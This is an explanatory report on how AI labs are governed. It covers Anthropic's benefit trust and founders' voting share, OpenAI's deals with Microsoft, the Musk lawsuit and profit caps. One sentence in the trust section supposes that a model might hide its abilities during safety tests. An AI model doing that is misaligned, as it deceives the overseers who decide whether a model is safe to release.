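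The last row matters most to investors. When Anthropic created the trust in 2023, it also created a board seat for investors in that funding round and later ones, so that they would always have a director of their own. Investors gave up that seat in the listed company. Stockholders there generally elect every director whom the trust does not, and the founders' share has a majority of those votes.

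Jay Kreps, whom the trust had elected, resigned in May 2026, and by early October the trust had not replaced him. This left the trust without a majority, since only three of the six remaining directors owed their seats to it. Under the certificate then in force, the chief executive broke ties, provided that he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. So if the trust's three directors had voted to delay a model and the other three to release it, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would have decided. He could not have broken a tie on a motion to dismiss him, because he would have had a conflict, but a tied motion normally fails anyway.

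For over four months, the trust had the right to appoint a majority of the board but had not done so. This was hardly the fault of Anthropic's managers, because only the trustees can fill the seat.

### The founders' share

The seven co-founders each own roughly 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the listing price. Together they own a little over 9% of the company, and they have promised to give away 80% of their holdings. With ordinary shares, they would soon have had very few votes. Even with ten votes per share, as Mark Zuckerberg has at Meta, they would have lost voting power as they gave the shares away.

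The single Class F share solves this problem for them, because its number of votes is not fixed. It carries however many votes are needed to make 50.1% of the total. Suppose the Class A shares carry 1,000 votes between them. They must make up the other 49.9%, so the founders' share carries:

1,000 × 50.1 ÷ 49.9 ≈ 1,004 votes

Now suppose Anthropic sells so much new stock that the Class A votes double:

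2,000 × 50.1 ÷ 49.9 ≈ 2,008 votes

The founders still have 50.1% of the votes. If their votes had been fixed at 1,004, they would now have about a third of the total. Anthropic can therefore sell as much stock as it likes to pay for computing without the founders losing control. A founder can give away 98% of their own shares and keep a say in how the Class F share is voted.

The founders may keep some of their influence even after giving stock away. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes two irrevocable proxies that let Dario Amodei vote Anthropic stock held by charities.

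Class A holders can normally decide a vote only when the founders disagree. If most of the founders cannot agree, their Class F votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if the founders are deadlocked over a merger and Class A holders support it by 600 votes to 400, the founders' 1,004 votes split by about 602 to 402, and the merger passes with 60%.

The rule is elegant because it gives the founders a reason to settle their differences and the public a say when they can't. But it also means that a serious dispute among Anthropic's leaders, perhaps over whether a model is too dangerous, might depend on investors who bought shares expecting the price to rise.

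If only three founders remain in the company that holds the Class F share, two of them might be able to direct 50.1% of the votes. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article, reported that once the share has lapsed, the board will divide into three groups of directors who serve three-year terms. With only about a third of the seats up for election each year, a hostile buyer would need at least two elections to take over the board. As long as the trust elects four of the seven directors, no buyer of Class A shares can get a majority, so the staggered terms would matter most if the trust had also lost its power.

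Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that someone who is not bound by the mission gets hold of the Class T share. Directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose, but it would be difficult to make them follow those provisions well, for the reasons that apply to any PBC.

The company justifies giving the founders votes by saying they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Their record is unusual, since they left OpenAI to build a lab with that mission written into its charter. The arguments for and against trusting any founder also apply to them, though seven people who must agree by majority are a somewhat better check than one.

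### How staff can overrule the trustees

The founders' 50.1% voting control does not extend to the trust's four seats, so they can't decide who fills them in an ordinary election. However, the board's nominating committee can send the trust's appointment or removal of a director to a vote of staff, who hold Class E shares. A month before the prospectus, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted employees to cast tie-breaking votes on some issues. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gave as one of the main lessons of the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

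It therefore matters who sits on the nominating committee, which can challenge the trust. One member is Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. The Nasdaq stock exchange normally requires independent directors to choose a company's nominees, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder has the power to elect most of the board. The trust has that power at Anthropic, so the exemption applied and the company could put its president on the committee.

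There is a good argument for letting staff decide. Some of them have run the safety tests and know far better than any outsider whether the trustees are right. Many turned down other jobs because they believed in the mission, and they would notice if the trust tried to install a director who didn't. The rule also protects the company against trustees who act rashly, a danger that Fried and Reiter take as seriously as trustees being too weak.

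The same rule could defeat the trust in the very cases the trust was created for. If the trustees removed a director for tolerating a reckless release, employees would be voting on a dispute that affected the value of their stock and involved the managers who decide their promotions. An employee who resigned in protest and went to work on safety at a rival lab would lose their vote. The founders would campaign in the building every day, while the trustees would be four outsiders most of the staff had never met.

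If referring a dispute to staff is optional, the committee's members are likely to do it only when they expect staff to side with them against the trust.

### The investor failsafe

Under the 2023 design, a sufficiently large majority of stockholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a failsafe in case the experiment went wrong, and some scholars call it a kill switch. The required majority grew as the trust gained seats, because Anthropic expected that by then it would know more about how the trust worked and have more at stake. Reports before the listing put the required majority at 85% of the votes.

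At any time, the trustees could also agree with the stockholders to amend the arrangement. They could do the same with the company's directors, but that option was supposed to end once the trust gained the power to elect most of the board, presumably to stop the trustees and the directors they had chosen from rewriting the rules between themselves.

Loops found nothing in the company's September 2026 certificate that let stockholders override the trust, and concluded that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement. If the 85% threshold applies in the listed company, its effect depends on which shares count toward it.

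If every vote counts, including those of the founders' share, investors cannot use the failsafe without the founders. All the Class A shares together come to only 49.9%. The founders could not use it alone either. They would start with 50.1% and need another 34.9 points from Class A:

34.9 ÷ 49.9 ≈ 70%

To remove the trust's powers, the founders would need the support of about 70% of the Class A votes, or slightly less counting the Class A shares they own. If most founders could not agree, and their share followed the Class A vote on this subject as on others, 85% of the Class A votes would be enough.

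If only Class A shares count, investors have a better chance, but still not a good one. Holders of more than 15% of the Class A votes could block the attempt. The founders own a little over 9% of all the company's shares, and a larger percentage of Class A, because that excludes Class N. A few loyal employees or early investors could supply the rest of the votes needed. If the threshold is 85% of all votes rather than of those cast, small shareholders who don't vote would also count against the change.

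If Class N also counts, the suppliers that hold it, such as Google and Amazon, could help reach or block the threshold. They would be an odd group to decide the future of a safety trust, since they sell Anthropic its computing power and Google also competes with it.

Anthropic priced the offering of 980 million shares, between 5% and 6% of the company, on November 18, 2026. People who bought shares in the listing could not use the failsafe without the support of nearly all the older investors. Because so many shareholders would have to agree, the failsafe will rarely deter trustees, although shareholders might agree quickly if the trust had wiped out half of the company's value.

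### Whether the trust is powerless

The best-known criticism of the trust came before any of these documents were public. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, that the details were secret, and that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Outsiders could not rule out that a few large investors could reach the majority required by the failsafe on their own.

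Anthropic said in 2023 that it wanted the trust to be hard to undo when the stakes are high, but also wanted to be able to fix the mistakes that the first version of such an unusual structure would probably contain. Morley's account similarly treats the failsafe as protection for stockholders against trustees with novel powers and no money at risk. That protection seems reasonable, because few investors would have bought shares in a company where five strangers could one day choose most of the board and nobody could correct a disaster.

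But the company's answer didn't require it to keep the threshold secret. Publishing the threshold wouldn't have weakened it, and outsiders would then have known how effective the trust was. Loops pointed out that the trust had apparently signed a voting agreement, also unpublished, which might have obliged it to elect directors in a particular way. On October 22, 2026, Bilanz still described the trust as opaque and its rules as undisclosed.

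Four days later the trust agreement and the founders' agreement became public as exhibits to the prospectus. This had taken more than three years, and it happened because the law requires companies to disclose such agreements before they sell shares to the public. That is a point in favor of listing, and a reason to be wary of governance that a private company describes only in its own blog posts.

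The structure now public does not support calling the trust "powerless". The trust can elect and remove four directors. Of those it chose, Hastings is the lead independent director, and Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's committee on safety and risk. A chief executive who has to persuade those three cannot simply ignore the trustees who elected them.

The critics were still right to ask who could overrule the trust, but they worried about investors. Since the listing, an alliance of founders and staff is more likely to cause trouble for a trustee, because it is much easier to assemble. The trust would be strong in a conflict with investors but fairly weak in one with Anthropic's own leaders. Whether that is a good design depends on which group seems more likely to abandon the mission.

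#### Empty seats

The vacancies are harder to defend. After Matheny and Christiano left, Anthropic announced that the trustees would elect replacements "in due course", and for a time the trust had three members. It was down to three again in September 2026, until Stubbs joined in October. Together with the empty seat on the board, this suggests that the trust has never treated filling vacancies as urgent.

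Finding trustees is difficult. They have to be distinguished, willing to spend time on the job and free of any financial interest in the company, and many people who understand AI well own shares in an AI company or work for one. But a trust that prepared a full list of acceptable candidates in advance could fill a seat in weeks. A vacancy also matters more in a small group, because with three trustees, two can remove a director.

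#### What the trustees know about AI

The prospectus describes trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Christiano, one of the first five trustees, had spent years on the technical problem of making AI systems do what people intend. None of the four trustees in office in October 2026 is known mainly for such work. Mowshowitz concluded that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

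That might be enough for much of the trust's work. Its main job is to pick directors, and judging people calls for experience more than technical knowledge. Bernanke has dealt with a crisis in which experts had underestimated the risks of complicated products. Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defense, and has spent a career testing surprising claims against data. Both can ask Anthropic for expert help, or for money to hire outside experts.

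Choosing trustees from outside the AI industry even has some advantage. Sarah Kreps of Cornell told Ortutay about "echo chambers" in Silicon Valley, where people believe their work is good for humanity. A former central banker and an astrophysicist are less likely than most to have spent the past decade in that environment. If the trust had five AI safety researchers, many of them would be former colleagues of the people they were supervising.

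Still, the trust exists mainly for extreme events, where general good sense helps least. Trustees might have to judge whether a model is hiding its abilities during tests, or whether the company's explanation for a strange result makes sense. If none of them can tell, they will tend to rely on the company's account. The two directors on the safety and risk committee, a pharmaceutical executive and a former government official, have the same difficulty. Filling the trust's empty seat with someone who has Christiano's background would make a large difference.

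### What the trustees have influenced

The trust's clearest effect is on who sits on the board. Without it, the founders and investors would have chosen all seven directors. They might well have chosen people like Hastings and Narasimhan too, since most large companies look for successful executives. The trust's influence would be easier to see if it had elected somebody whom an ordinary board would never have considered.

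Trustees also advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, and they reportedly had some influence on the limited rollout of Mythos, a model the company considered too capable to offer to everyone at once. Anthropic created the trust for this kind of decision, since a wider release would presumably have brought in more money, while the danger fell largely on people who were not customers.

It's hard to know how much credit the trustees deserve. Anthropic's founders have told investors with some pride that they held back their most capable model, so they probably did not need much persuading. Advice that managers already agree with can still improve a decision, for example by making the limits stricter or keeping them in place longer. But we can't tell from such advice what would have happened if Dario Amodei had wanted a full release and the trustees had not.

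The trustees' one public outlet is the commentary at the end of Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), in which the company assesses its own progress. Anthropic plans to publish the report every year, twice as often as Delaware requires. In her foreword, Daniela Amodei wrote that she wouldn't expect anyone to take the company's progress on faith. The report sets out five goals against which readers can judge the company, the first of which is that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved".

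The trustees could use their position easily and effectively by writing a critical commentary there. It would need no board vote or referral to staff, and investors, employees and reporters would read it closely. If the trustees thought the company was failing at its first goal, they could write that, and the founders would find it very awkward to leave the page out.

There is no public case of the trustees removing a director or getting the board to do something the founders opposed. The trust may have won disagreements in private, since managers who know that four directors answer to the trust have a reason to compromise early. The vacancy on the board makes this a little less likely, because trustees who were using the threat of a majority to win arguments would probably have wanted to make sure they had one.

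## Setting terms on the money: donors, strategic investors and shareholders

An AI lab's funders can set terms on their money even when they cannot choose most of the board, as at OpenAI and Anthropic. They have the most influence before they pay. A donor who has already given everything can usually only complain, but an investor who still owes half the money can see what the company does before paying the rest.

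### Two gifts to OpenAI

In March 2017 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, committed $30 million to OpenAI over three years. Each year's $10 million equalled about a fifth of what OpenAI spent in 2018. As part of the arrangement, Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy wrote that it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money.

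Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave it about $38 million in its early years and sat on its board until he resigned in February 2018.

A board seat gives a donor a vote on the organisation's decisions. Karnofsky was a director when OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, so he could question the plan at board meetings, while Musk by then could only object from outside. But a director has one vote among several and owes a fiduciary duty to the charity, not to the donor who asked for the seat.

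Board seats are also temporary. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, after his wife, Daniela Amodei, had left the company to co-found Anthropic. Neither he nor Musk was still on the board to vote when Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion in 2023.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued in federal court in August 2024. His two main claims before the jury were that OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had breached a charitable trust and had unjustly enriched themselves. A charitable trust in this sense is a duty that can arise when someone gives property for a specific charitable purpose and the recipient accepts it on that basis. Musk also accused Microsoft of helping with the breach.

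Elon Musk wanted the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure and redirect $150 billion to charity, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). He also wanted Altman off the board.

Musk's best evidence was a set of 2015 messages, which Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) describes. When Altman asked him for $30 million over five years, Musk replied that they had to discuss governance, because he didn't want to fund something that went "in what turns out to be the wrong direction". Weeks later, Altman wrote that he planned a "pure play" nonprofit with a "crystal clear focus" on developing AI safely and distributing it widely.

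Musk's lawyers argued that this exchange attached a condition to his gifts. The defence replied that the gifts were not specific enough to create a trust, and that OpenAI had spent the money years ago. Altman and OpenAI also denied promising that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit forever. They claimed that Musk knew this and sued because he could not have sole control of the company, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported.

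As the defence pointed out, Altman was describing a plan in the messages, and neither man wrote down what would happen to the money if the plan changed. Two weeks into the trial, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that neither side had produced a decisive document or contract.

The jurors never had to interpret the messages, because they stopped at the first question on their form, whether Musk had sued in time. He had three years to bring the claim about the charitable trust, so he could not rely on a breach that he knew or should have known about before August 2021. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit in 2019. Musk answered that the breach wasn't complete, or at least that he didn't know of it, until Microsoft's investment in 2023 removed the caps on investors' profits, according to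 Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, all nine jurors decided that he had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

As a result, no one decided whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust or whether OpenAI breached it. The jury also didn't consider OpenAI's argument that Musk had behaved badly by trying to hire away its staff. The trial didn't examine whether OpenAI develops AI safely, because the judge repeatedly stopped both sides from arguing about that.

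It is also unclear how often a donor can bring such a case. OpenAI (2025) argued in a pretrial motion that Musk had no standing (the legal right to sue) over the alleged trust. The two sides were still filing briefs on a related question during the trial's first week. Musk maintained that a California statute lets donors sue if the charity solicited their gifts, according to MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026).

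Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, where appeals often take a year or more. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because the date when his time to sue ran out was a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn a jury on the facts. According to the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, the appeals court will probably deal only with a narrow legal question, perhaps when a reasonable person should have realised that OpenAI had changed.

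That article also concludes that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's purpose. Very few donors could pay for a three-week trial against OpenAI and Microsoft. Musk could, but he also owned a competing lab, so the defence could easily argue that he was suing to hurt a rival.

### What a donor should put in writing

Musk had asked for a discussion of governance, but he needed a signed agreement. A donor who wants to fund a lab today could ask for these terms:

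- **A purpose that a judge can apply.** "AI for the benefit of humanity" leaves almost everything open. "Research whose results the charity will publish" is much easier to check.
- **The events that matter.** Examples are moving the charity's researchers or inventions into a company with investors, or giving up control of that company.
- **Prompt notice.** The charity could have to write to the donor within 30 days of any such event. The donor would then have little excuse for suing late, and the charity would have little excuse for keeping quiet.
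- **A consequence.** The charity might have to pass unspent money, or part of what it receives for its inventions, to another named charity. A refund to the donor could cause tax problems.
- **The right to sue.** The agreement should name who can enforce it, including someone who will take over if the donor dies or loses interest.
- **Payment in instalments.** A donor who dislikes what the charity is doing can then stop paying without going to court.

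A young charity may refuse some of these terms, sometimes rightly. According to Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, OpenAI believed in 2019 that it needed more capital than it could raise from donors. An absolute ban on for-profit subsidiaries might have left it without the computing power to pursue its mission. A duty to give notice, or to keep a stated share of any new company, would have let OpenAI adapt while giving the donor a specific term to enforce.

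### Microsoft's rights over OpenAI

A strategic investor is also a supplier, customer or competitor of the company it funds, and Microsoft has been all three to OpenAI. Microsoft briefly had a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board but has never had a voting seat, and most of its influence has come from contracts.

The strangest term in those contracts concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI). Microsoft could use OpenAI's technology commercially, but only until OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, followed the public wording of this clause from 2019 until it disappeared. The main versions of the deal were:

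| Date | What AGI would change | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft's license covers only technology from before AGI | Microsoft becomes OpenAI's preferred partner for selling that technology |
| 2023 | The same, but AGI reportedly means systems able to earn the earliest investors their maximum profit, about $100 billion | Microsoft invests another $10 billion |
| October 2025 | Microsoft keeps its rights to models and products until 2032 either way, but its share of revenue ends and it may lose access to research methods sooner. Outside experts must confirm that OpenAI has reached AGI | Microsoft gets a 27% stake and may pursue AGI itself. OpenAI orders another $250 billion of cloud services |
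| April 2026 | Apparently nothing | Microsoft's license to 2032 is no longer exclusive. OpenAI pays Microsoft a capped share of revenue until 2030 |

If OpenAI built something powerful enough to transform the economy, the original clause could have served the mission well by letting the nonprofit board keep the technology from a company that wanted to sell it as fast as possible. But OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, so it could also threaten to declare AGI early. Microsoft reportedly worried about this (Fortune, 2025).

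The $100 billion test of 2023 removed much of that protection, because Microsoft would lose its rights only once OpenAI could pay it and the other early investors in full. OpenAI's board might have had to license a system it considered too dangerous to license if the system could not yet earn enough.

Microsoft improved its position further when OpenAI restructured in 2025. OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent, and stood to lose up to $10 billion of funding if it didn't finish restructuring by the end of the year, according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*. The deal OpenAI (2025) announced that October gave Microsoft rights to models built after AGI and let it pursue AGI alone or with other partners. This is probably the clearest case of an investor influencing a lab's future without a vote on its board.

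OpenAI also gained, because Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing contracts and long-standing limits on how OpenAI could raise capital ended, a second Fortune article (2025) reported. In February 2026 Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI as part of a wider partnership. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the partnership but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026).

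Two months later the companies changed their agreement again. OpenAI (2026) announced that it could now sell all its products through any cloud provider, and that its payments to Microsoft would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took those words to mean that the AGI clause was no longer in effect.

OpenAI's payments to Microsoft are 20% of revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. If that applies to all of OpenAI's revenue, which was running at about $50 billion a year in November 2026, Microsoft would receive about $10 billion a year until the payments reached an undisclosed cap. OpenAI would owe this whether or not it made a profit, so it would have less money for work that doesn't bring in revenue, including long safety tests.

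Microsoft had paid $11.9 billion into OpenAI by June 2026, and in the preceding twelve months it took in $24.1 billion of revenue from their commercial agreements, according to 陆 (2026), in *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温*. Much of that revenue must have gone on running the servers, so it isn't all profit, but it gives Microsoft a strong interest in OpenAI continuing to grow. Microsoft also depends on OpenAI to some extent, since OpenAI may account for about 70% of its AI revenue.

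### Suppliers that own part of Anthropic

Amazon and Google are two of Anthropic's largest outside shareholders. After Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, Amazon owned 14.6% of its stock and Google owned 13.4%, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). At the listing value of $1.5 trillion, those stakes were worth about $219 billion and $201 billion. Their shares generally carry no votes. Fortune (2026) reported from court documents that Google had also agreed to limit its stake to 15%.

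The buyers in the private sale alongside the listing were Google, Microsoft, the chip companies NVIDIA, AMD, Broadcom and Micron, and an investment arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC. Five of the seven already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners.

Anthropic has promised to buy computing capacity from three of its shareholders: at least $121.3 billion from Google, $110.0 billion from Amazon and $44.9 billion from Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. The total of $276.2 billion equals about four years of Anthropic's revenue at the pace of the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity.

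Investments in AI labs often come with orders for the investor's products. In April 2026 Amazon put another $5 billion into Anthropic and offered up to $20 billion more, on top of the $8 billion it had invested earlier. Anthropic in turn committed to spending at least $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. If Amazon invests the full $33 billion, Anthropic's spending commitment will be about three times that amount.

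An investor that also sells to a lab has somewhat different interests from an ordinary shareholder. Suppose Anthropic buys $1 billion of extra Google cloud capacity that it will never need. Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic, so it would bear about $134 million of the waste. But if its profit margin on cloud services is 30%, it would also earn $300 million from the sale. Google would gain overall, while nearly all of Anthropic's other owners would lose.

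Without a vote, Google can't order Anthropic to buy anything, but it can offer financing that makes a purchase easier. Broadcom also agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes, which are promises to pay later, instead of cash rent for chips. Rijo found that the notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period", and that Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic paid $1 billion of rent this way and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion at the lower rate or $1.90 billion at the higher.

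Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic stock in November, so it can be Anthropic's landlord, lender and part-owner at the same time. A missed rent payment would affect it in all three roles.

Suppliers wouldn't necessarily use their influence to make Anthropic less careful. Google sells its own Gemini models, so it might gain if Anthropic delayed a competing one, and Anthropic would still owe it the agreed minimum for computing during the delay. The pressure to hurry comes mostly from the bills, which Anthropic has to pay however long it spends on testing. Zinner notes that the existence of these contractual rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

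### Money that arrives in stages

Investors in startups usually pay in stages, so a company that offends them may not get the next payment. Even a company whose board is completely independent of its investors may need that money for next year's computers. In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026), Gad Weiss, a legal scholar at New York University, studies companies that divide control and profit in ways meant to put the public interest first. Weiss argues that staged funding lets investors put pressure on such companies even when they have no formal power over them.

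In April 2026 Google committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic, with $10 billion provided immediately and the remaining $30 billion dependent on milestones. The contracts let Google tie that money to revenue targets, which Anthropic blacked out in the copies it made public.

Suppose a lab will receive $10 billion if it meets one target, a certain revenue by December 31. It has a model ready in November, but some staff want to test it for two more months. The delay would cost $2 billion of profit, as in the earlier example, and the lab would also miss the target and lose the $10 billion, or at least have to renegotiate it. The directors would know about the deadline, so they would feel pressure to release the model on time even if nobody at the investing company mentioned safety or threatened anyone.

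A stock market listing can reduce this pressure. In a $26 billion private sale at Anthropic's listing, Google bought about $10 billion of shares and AMD bought $2.5 billion. Both purchases counted toward funding the two companies had earlier promised on conditions, so nearly half of the sale replaced conditional funding with cash that Anthropic already has. Anthropic must still meet conditions to receive another $10 billion from Google and up to $2.5 billion from AMD. Disappointed public shareholders can sell their shares, but they cannot take back the money they paid the company.

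Weiss suggests that these structures may be "better understood as PR instruments" that advertise a commitment to safety rather than enforce it. OpenAI's experience partly supports this. In 2025, with up to $10 billion of funding at stake, it removed the cap on investors' returns. But the attorneys general made it keep the nonprofit's control of the board, and investors went ahead with the funding anyway. Investors seem to have cared more about removing limits on their profit than about getting votes, so founders might expect the financial parts of a mission structure to give way first.

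Weiss has also pointed out that investors' demands can be good for the public. On a Lawfare podcast, he gave the example of a structure that lets OpenAI attract money and staff on better terms and become a stronger competitor. That helps the public only if OpenAI is more careful than the companies it would otherwise lose to, or if its products are better for people.

### Profit caps and the windfall clause

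OpenAI tried to put its mission into the terms of investment by capping investors' returns. When it created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it limited the first investors' returns to 100 times what they had put in, as *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian? (2025)* describes. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples for later investors.

An investor who put in $10 million under the first cap could receive at most:

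$10 million × 100 = $1 billion

With a cap of $1 billion, an investor whose stake would otherwise have been worth $3 billion would keep $1 billion, and the remaining $2 billion would go to the nonprofit. If the stake was worth $900 million, the investor would keep all of it.

A cap this high therefore does little to reduce everyday commercial pressure. An investor whose $10 million has grown to $50 million wants more profit as much as any other shareholder does. The cap was meant for a future in which AGI makes one company extremely rich, and in that future it might have given the public more money than any charity has ever had.

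A cap can also rise over time. Musk's lawyers argued at the trial that the stake Microsoft obtained in 2023 grew by 20% a year. An entitlement growing that fast doubles in less than four years and is about 95 times as large after 25 years, so the cap might never take effect.

When OpenAI replaced the caps with ordinary shares in October 2025, its nonprofit received 26% of them and a warrant for more. Whether it gained depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. The total of the old caps is secret, but suppose that investors and employees were entitled to the first $1 trillion and the nonprofit to everything above it. Leaving out the warrant and the nonprofit's small earlier shareholding, it would receive:

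| What OpenAI is eventually worth | Under the cap | With 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

With these numbers, the nonprofit is better off under the new terms if OpenAI ends up worth less than about $1.35 trillion, and worse off above that. At very high valuations, the warrant would recover some of the loss, though probably not most of it. The Foundation exchanged an enormous but unlikely payment for a large and fairly likely one. That trade is sensible for a charity that wants to fund medical research, but worse for people who expect AGI to put much of the world's income into a few companies, since the cap was meant to address their concern.

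OpenAI's restructuring removed the ceiling on returns for investors and employees. Before the change, Microsoft reportedly had a claim on roughly 49% of OpenAI's profits, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*. Microsoft accepted a smaller percentage, but its returns are no longer capped.

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed the windfall clause, which would do something similar at any AI company, whatever its legal form. A company would promise in advance to give away part of its profits if they became extraordinarily large relative to world economic output. The percentage would rise with the profits, much as income tax rates rise with income.

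Suppose the world's output is $100 trillion a year, and a company has promised 1% of any profit between $100 billion and $1 trillion and 20% of any profit above that. If it earns $3 trillion in a year, it owes:

1% × $900 billion + 20% × $2 trillion = $409 billion

A company making $50 billion would owe nothing, so the promise costs little today, and investors might accept it for that reason. It would also let the company raise money in the ordinary way, unlike a cap that investors have to consider whenever they buy shares.

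But shareholders would have the most reason to fight a windfall clause just when keeping it became expensive. OpenAI dropped its cap on investors' returns once the company was worth about $500 billion and investors could imagine reaching the limit. A windfall clause would need an outside enforcer, such as a foundation that had signed the contract and could sue for the money. No leading lab appears to have adopted such a clause.

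### What shareholders of listed companies can ask for

Shareholders in a listed company can submit proposals for a shareholder vote. Under the federal rule in force in 2024, a shareholder could usually submit one after holding $25,000 of stock for a year, or a smaller amount for longer. Most proposals are advisory requests for the board to publish a report or adopt a policy, so the board can ignore them even if they pass.

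Several proposals in 2024 concerned AI:

| Company | What the proposal asked for | Votes in favor | Votes held by founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | A yearly report on the risk of misinformation from generative AI | About 17% | About 61% |
| Alphabet | The same | About 18% | Just over half |
| Amazon | A board committee on AI | About 10% | Roughly a tenth |
| Microsoft | A report on how it obtains data to train AI | About 36% | Very few |

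The founders of Meta and Alphabet held enough votes to decide the result on their own. The 17% vote for the proposal at Meta understates its support among other shareholders. If holders of 70% of the votes that Mark Zuckerberg did not control took part, his shares carried about 69% of the votes cast, and the proposal would have won more than half of the remaining 31%.

No founder holds a majority at Amazon or Microsoft, and the proposals failed there too. Large investment funds hold much of the stock in both companies, and they often side with management when they think a company already publishes enough. Still, 36% support at Microsoft was high for a proposal the board opposed. After a result like that, a board that expects to face the same shareholders every year has some reason to publish more, whereas Zuckerberg can disregard one without risking his position.

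Anthropic's co-founders can defeat any ordinary proposal if most of them agree, so its public shareholders are now in much the same position as Meta's.

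## What happens when a board uses its power

Mission guardians have openly fought the people who run or own their company, and lost, in two well-documented cases: OpenAI in November 2023 and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's from 2021 onwards. Some scholars conclude that guardians are too weak to resist financial pressure, and others add that guardians may use their power recklessly.

### Five days at OpenAI

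In autumn 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members. Three worked at the company: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive; Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

Sutskever said in a deposition in October 2025 that he had spent at least a year considering whether to propose Altman's removal. He had waited until several directors left and most of the board was no longer obviously friendly with Altman. The outside directors then asked him to write down his evidence. He sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to shut the discussions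 down.

Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever believed her and didn't check her account with the other people he named. One of his charges concerned whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, had to pass a safety review. He admitted in the deposition that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review.

The outside directors also had complaints. According to a press report that Fried and Reiter cite, the board learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened. Altman had also clashed with Toner over a paper in which she criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. Sutskever recalled discussing with Altman whether she should leave the board, so the dispute was partly about who would stay on it.

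At noon on Friday, November 17, the directors told Altman on a video call that he was no longer chief executive or a director. Four of the six directors had voted for this, the smallest possible majority, so the plan depended on all four continuing to support it. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive, and Brockman resigned in protest. Microsoft, which had committed up to $13 billion to OpenAI, got a few minutes' notice.

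Over the weekend, investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital campaigned for Altman's return. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die. One of them replied that destroying it "could be consistent with the board's mission". OpenAI had already advised every investor in writing to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation" and warned them that the mission came before profit.

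The directors also spoke to Anthropic about a merger. Sutskever testified that he opposed the idea and that his colleagues were much more supportive. Toner publicly called this false, according to the Marketing AI Institute, and denied arranging the call.

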